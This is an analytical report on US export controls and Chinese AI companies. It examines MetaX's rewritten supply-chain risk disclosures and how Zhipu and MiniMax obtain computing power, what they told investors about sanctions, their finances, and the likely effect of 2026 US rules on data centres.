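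MetaX describes the C600 as made with an "all-domestic process". That claim is about manufacturing and may not cover the chip's memory or the design software (EDA). MetaX is more cautious about those, saying it has made "certain breakthroughs" in finding Chinese sources for wafers, packaging, memory, EDA and licensed designs. Huatai United Securities used the same words about the end of 2025.

Chinese manufacturing also has a technical drawback. MetaX says the C600 is considerably faster than the C500, but it also says good GPU design can make up for performance lost to an older manufacturing process, in effect admitting that the processes available to it are behind the best.

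The third generation will be a harder test because MetaX describes it as a much more powerful chip that needs an advanced process. It was still in development in June 2026, when MetaX had spent 352 million yuan of a planned 2.04 billion.

MetaX still has money tied up in supplies, even after the C600's arrival. Its prepayments rose by 163% in the first half of 2026, to 2.20 billion yuan. It may be paying Chinese suppliers to reserve capacity for the new chip, although it does not identify who received the money. Prepayments and inventory together equal more than three years of MetaX's cost of sales at that half-year's rate, compared with almost two years at Biren, which is designated while MetaX is not.

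MetaX can afford this for now. In June 2026 it had 4.35 billion yuan in cash, enough for about 20 months at the rate of cash outflow in the first half of the year. It also had a similar amount in financial assets.

### The disappearance of HBM from the warning

MetaX rewrote its supply-chain warning in the half-year report. It still says that US policy restricts its access to advanced foundries, but it now lists "raw materials" instead of HBM as the second restricted item. It cut the sentences about foreign suppliers, EDA tools and licensed designs. It now says a breakdown in supply would threaten "some" parts of its operations, a limit that was not in the draft prospectus. It also removed wafers and HBM from its warning about prepayments.

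These edits look deliberate, because MetaX copies much of its risk chapter from one filing to the next. The half-year report repeats the explanation that stockpiling had sharply increased inventory, although inventory fell by 4% over those six months.

One possible reason is that MetaX now depends less on foreign suppliers, which the start of C600 production supports. The other is that it has become more careful about what it publishes, to protect any foreign company that still sells it HBM. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because MetaX did not claim any new progress in finding Chinese memory and still reports a restriction on materials.

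MetaX also plans to list in Hong Kong. Its shareholders have approved the plan, but regulators have not. To list there, MetaX would have to assess its exposure to sanctions in a new prospectus, as Biren did, so investors may soon get a fuller account of the risk.

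## Zhipu and MiniMax: access to computing power for AI models

Zhipu and MiniMax need computing power to train and run their models, but they do not make chips, so they do not need a foundry or a supply of HBM. Training a new model uses a large group of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes a little computing power for each request, and the total grows with the number of users. A developer can buy servers for this work or rent them from a cloud provider.

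A company that rents computing power can move its software to another provider with some delay, while Biren or MetaX would have to adapt a chip design to a new factory. But a renter can't stockpile computing time the way the chip designers stockpiled memory and wafers. At the end of September 2025, MiniMax's prepayments, other receivables and other assets totaled US$11.8 million, down from the end of 2024.

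When a developer rents computing power, the cloud provider buys the chips, so the licence requirement applies to the sale to the provider. The developer can therefore correctly state that it buys nothing American while still depending on American chips. Zhipu and MiniMax both gave investors assurances that should be read with this in mind.

### Zhipu's claim that the designation did no harm

Zhipu first responded to its designation with a WeChat post saying that it "strongly opposes" the decision (Cash, 2025, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*). It was calmer with investors. In the near-final draft of its prospectus, Zhipu reported that BIS had designated the parent company and nine subsidiaries, which matches the ten entities in the US notice. In its summary, it neither mentioned nor disputed BIS's reason, that Zhipu had allegedly helped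 China's military modernisation.

Zhipu argued instead that it had not relied on any item subject to the EAR between 2022 and mid-2025, so the designation had done it no material harm. Its directors expected no such harm in the near future, provided the United States did not expand the restrictions or the scope of entities on the list. Its sanctions lawyers advised that the designation "does not and will not" have a material adverse effect.

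Taken literally, this surprisingly broad claim means that Zhipu depended neither on Nvidia's chips nor on fast chips from a Chinese foundry that uses American machines. Nvidia's chips are subject to the EAR and, under the rules as written, so are those foundry chips. Yet Zhipu was not on the Entity List for the first three of those three and a half years, and its main suppliers included sellers of computing hardware, servers and network equipment.

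Zhipu's claim is more plausible if it refers to what the company received rather than what it used. At the time, BIS did not treat computing power provided over a network as an export, so a lawyer could argue that a company renting time on Nvidia chips had received no controlled item. "Rely" is also vague, and may not cover goods that Zhipu used but could have replaced. Zhipu did not explain in the summary which meaning it intended, or name the chips it used.

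Zhipu's products lend some support to the claim that the designation did it no harm. In July 2025, six months after the designation, Zhipu released GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Frost & Sullivan, the consultant Zhipu hired for its prospectus, ranked the model third in the world across 12 benchmarks. GLM-4.6 followed in September and took first place on the coding leaderboard CodeArena in November. Zhipu could hardly have built these models without access to computing power, but it may have trained them partly on hardware it already had, which will age.

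In its summary, Zhipu put its designation under a separate heading near the end, next to recent developments, and not among the 12 major risks. Biren had listed its own designation as a separate main risk. The fifth of Zhipu's 12 risks was its reliance on other companies for computing resources, including the danger that they might raise their prices. Even if Zhipu never imports a chip, a designation would be most likely to hurt it through this reliance.

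*Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd* (2026), an online compilation of sanctions data, shows that Zhipu was still on the US government's consolidated screening list in late April 2026 and also places it on a Taiwanese export-control list. Taiwanese companies build much of the world's AI server hardware, so the Taiwanese listing could obstruct purchases that US rules alone would not.

### Zhipu's computing bill

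Zhipu's accounts show how quickly its need for computing grew. Amounts are in millions of yuan.

| Period | Revenue | Research and development | Computing fees in cost of revenue | Gross margin on cloud services | Largest supplier's share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 0 | 76.1% | 33.1% |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 12.0 | 31.0% | 16.4% |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 30.2 | 3.4% | 15.6% |
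| First half of 2025 | 190.9 | 1,594.7 | 35.8 | −0.4% | 13.4% |

Zhipu's research and development spending grew 26-fold in two years. The company attributes the growth to a larger research team and to buying substantially more computing services and hardware. Computing probably accounted for the larger part. Zhipu had 657 research staff in June 2025. If each cost one million yuan a year, they would account for about 330 million of the 1,595 million yuan spent in the first half of 2025. This is only a rough guide, because some of the rest went on data, share awards and other costs.

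The fees for running models for customers are far smaller, partly because many customers provide the hardware. In the first half of 2025, 85% of Zhipu's revenue came from "on-premise" projects, in which the customer runs the model on its own machines. These customers have to find their own chips, so a chip shortage in China could reduce Zhipu's sales even if it didn't affect Zhipu's own servers.

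Cloud services, for which Zhipu has to supply the computing, brought in the other 15%. Their gross margin fell from 76.1% in 2022 to just below zero in the first half of 2025. Price competition could explain the fall as easily as expensive chips, and Zhipu's figures don't separate the two. Zhipu had no margin left on these services to absorb a rise in computing prices. It still told investors that it was directing resources towards them, which would make it more dependent on computing suppliers. By November 2025, its models were processing an average of 4.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day.

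Zhipu's balance sheet weakly suggests that the company changed how it obtained computing power after the designation. Its long-term assets, which include computing hardware, rose from 62 million yuan at the end of 2022 to 997 million a year later and 1,360 million at the end of 2024, but were almost unchanged six months after that. This would be consistent with Zhipu having stopped expanding its own hardware and renting more. But long-term assets also include investments, and because equipment depreciates, a flat total suggests that Zhipu was still adding long-term assets of some kind.

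Access to computing power also affects how long Zhipu's money will last. The company used 327 million yuan a month in the first half of 2025, up from 195 million in 2024. At the end of October 2025 it had 8.9 billion yuan in cash, short-term investments and committed bank loans, enough for about 27 months at the first-half rate. In its own estimate, Zhipu assumed it would make no substantial capital investments. If rented computing became scarce and Zhipu had to buy many servers, the money would run out sooner.

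### Why Zhipu excluded US investors

In a notice of December 19, 2025, Zhipu, whose formal English name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, barred the sale of its shares to US persons under two sets of rules, neither of which is an export control.

Regulation S, part of US securities law, lets a company sell shares outside the United States without registering them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Many foreign companies use it to avoid the cost and disclosure of registration, so its appearance in the notice indicates little about Zhipu.

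The other is the Treasury Department's rule on US investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, which Biren had warned US investors about. The rule generally prohibits new US investments in AI developers on BIS's Entity List, with exceptions such as some publicly traded shares. Zhipu's designation therefore affected who could buy into its offering, even though the Entity List itself does not cover shares.

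MiniMax, which is not designated, expected milder treatment. It told investors that the Treasury would probably require US buyers to report a purchase but would not forbid it, and that some investors had already said they would file a report. Whether a purchase is forbidden depends partly on how much computing power MiniMax uses to train its models, so using more to improve them could lose the company American capital. MiniMax warned that changes in its technology could bring it under the prohibition.

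### MiniMax's exposure through its suppliers

MiniMax describes itself as a global AI foundation model company, meaning it builds large general-purpose models. Its products include the video generator Hailuo AI and the chatbot app Talkie. By September 2025 it had served a cumulative total of more than 200 million users in over 200 countries and regions. It was not on the Entity List when it went public, and its sanctions lawyers advised that it had not been subject to sanctions and had complied with US export controls in all material respects.

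MiniMax discussed export controls at length in two overlapping risk factors. It described the BIS rules of October 2022 and December 2024, the affiliates rule and its suspension, and the US government's April 2025 decision to require a licence for Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China so that it would meet the earlier performance limits. The decision matters to a company that rents computing power because it showed that a Chinese cloud provider could lose access to a chip it had been free to buy.

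MiniMax then argued that its direct exposure was small. It said it had developed its products without directly using material US software or technology, and without material components from US suppliers. The word "directly" limits this claim, as "rely" limits Zhipu's. MiniMax also warned that export controls could stop its technology suppliers in China from obtaining hardware they need to serve it, and that this could materially harm its operations. The warning implies that some of MiniMax's computing suppliers are in China and that they may need chips covered by US controls.

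MiniMax also acknowledged using some US service providers for its international business. It said that non-US suppliers could generally replace them at comparable quality and price, but that switching could take time and cause delays. In those passages, MiniMax did not name the providers, specify their services or state where its data centres are. The providers may therefore supply computing power or something much less important.

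Cloud computing is one of MiniMax's largest costs. Its operating expenses rose from US$14.4 million in 2022 to US$290.4 million in 2024, mainly because it spent more on outside cloud services for training. Research and development expenses were US$180.3 million in the first nine months of 2025, more than three times its revenue. In a separate risk factor, MiniMax warned that its cloud providers could restrict its access or end their contracts, causing "temporary" disruption and extra costs. This assumes that another provider would have spare capacity, which might not be true if new US controls affected every Chinese cloud provider at once.

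MiniMax's overseas business also exposes it to decisions by American companies. Apple removed an earlier version of Talkie from its App Store in some countries between December 2024 and February 2025, and average daily downloads fell by about 16,800. According to MiniMax, Apple gave no reason, and nothing suggests that export controls played a part. Even so, the removal shows how much such a decision can affect a business with no US designation. Zhipu is less exposed because it earned almost all its revenue in mainland China until 2025.

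### How the two companies planned to cope

Neither company presented investors with one overall plan for dealing with US restrictions. They had other reasons for several of the measures that could help them.

Zhipu and MiniMax both spread their purchases across suppliers. Zhipu's largest supplier accounted for 33.1% of its purchases in 2022 and 13.4% in the first half of 2025, whereas Biren came to depend more on its largest supplier over roughly the same period. MiniMax delivers its products through "a number of" cloud providers. Having several suppliers protects a developer if one fails or drops it as a customer, but helps much less if they all buy the same chips.

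Zhipu's stronger defence is that its models can run on different kinds of hardware. It told investors that they work across clouds and chipsets, and that it designs computing infrastructure with partners. Zhipu presented this as a convenience for customers, but it would also make replacing American chips with Chinese ones easier. But running a model on a new chip is easier than training one on it, and Zhipu did not claim in its summary that it could train its largest models on any chip it chose.

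Using Chinese chips would not remove the risk from US policy either. On the day BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List, it also added 11 entities linked to Sophgo, a Chinese provider of customised computing power, Zhang reported. The troubles of Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX show how much the supply of Chinese chips depends on US rules.

More efficient models would let a developer do more with the computing power it can get. Zhipu offers GLM-4.5-Air, which has less than a third as many parameters as GLM-4.5. MiniMax described "mixture-of-experts" designs, which activate only part of a model for each piece of text, as an advance across the industry. Neither company presented efficiency as an answer to export controls. Lower costs can also attract enough new use to cancel the saving in computing power.

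Neither Zhipu's summary nor MiniMax's risk factors described a reserve of chips or computing time, but both companies had financial reserves. Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of its listing proceeds on research into large models and another 10% on its platform, including tools and infrastructure for training and running models. MiniMax held US$714 million in financial assets in September 2025. A developer can use money to outbid others for expensive computing power, but not to buy it from a supplier that is legally barred from providing it.

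### What the 2026 rules changed

BIS's January 2026 decision to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case could help MiniMax through its Chinese suppliers. Zhipu may gain little even if the same suppliers receive H200s, because buyers must screen their own customers, and a cloud provider that wants to keep its supply has good reason to turn away a designated company such as Zhipu.

The rule of November 19, 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies reaches further because it can affect Zhipu and MiniMax even if they do not own or import chips.

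The limit above which chip suppliers need a licence, about 760 Nvidia H100s, is low compared with MiniMax's budget. Renting that many chips for nine months, at an assumed US$2 per chip per hour, would cost about US$10 million, or roughly 6% of MiniMax's research and development spending in the first nine months of 2025. One overseas data centre handling a modest share of MiniMax's training could therefore exceed the limit, and would reach it sooner if the centre also served other Chinese customers. MiniMax might stay below the limit by using several small sites, but training a large model works best on many chips in one place.

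MiniMax is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, according to its *Global Offering* notice of December 31, 2025, but this probably does not protect it from US export controls. BIS's chip rules generally depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and MiniMax told investors that its principal place of business is in China.

The rule could affect either company, but it seems more likely to affect MiniMax. MiniMax has users around the world and US service providers for its international business, which gives it a practical reason to rent computing power outside China. This evidence is circumstantial, because MiniMax did not state in its risk factors that it rented advanced chips abroad. It warned generally that controls could become stricter but did not single out a ban on such rentals as a risk.

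Zhipu's foreign business was smaller, and the rule should not affect most of it. Customers in Malaysia and Singapore brought in 17.9 million yuan in the first half of 2025, about 11% of its on-premise revenue. They run Zhipu's models on their own hardware, so they are not providing computing power to a Chinese company. But if Zhipu rents foreign data centres to train models or serve its cloud customers, it faces the same limit as MiniMax, and BIS is likely to be stricter with a licence application that involves a designated company.

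The rule also undermines Zhipu's assurance to investors. Its directors had expected no material harm on the assumption that the United States would not expand its export restrictions, and BIS has now expanded them. A further expansion could follow on January 10, 2027, when the suspension of the affiliates rule is due to end. Data centres that already exceed the November limit have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence, so Zhipu's and MiniMax's 2026 accounts are unlikely to show much of the effect.
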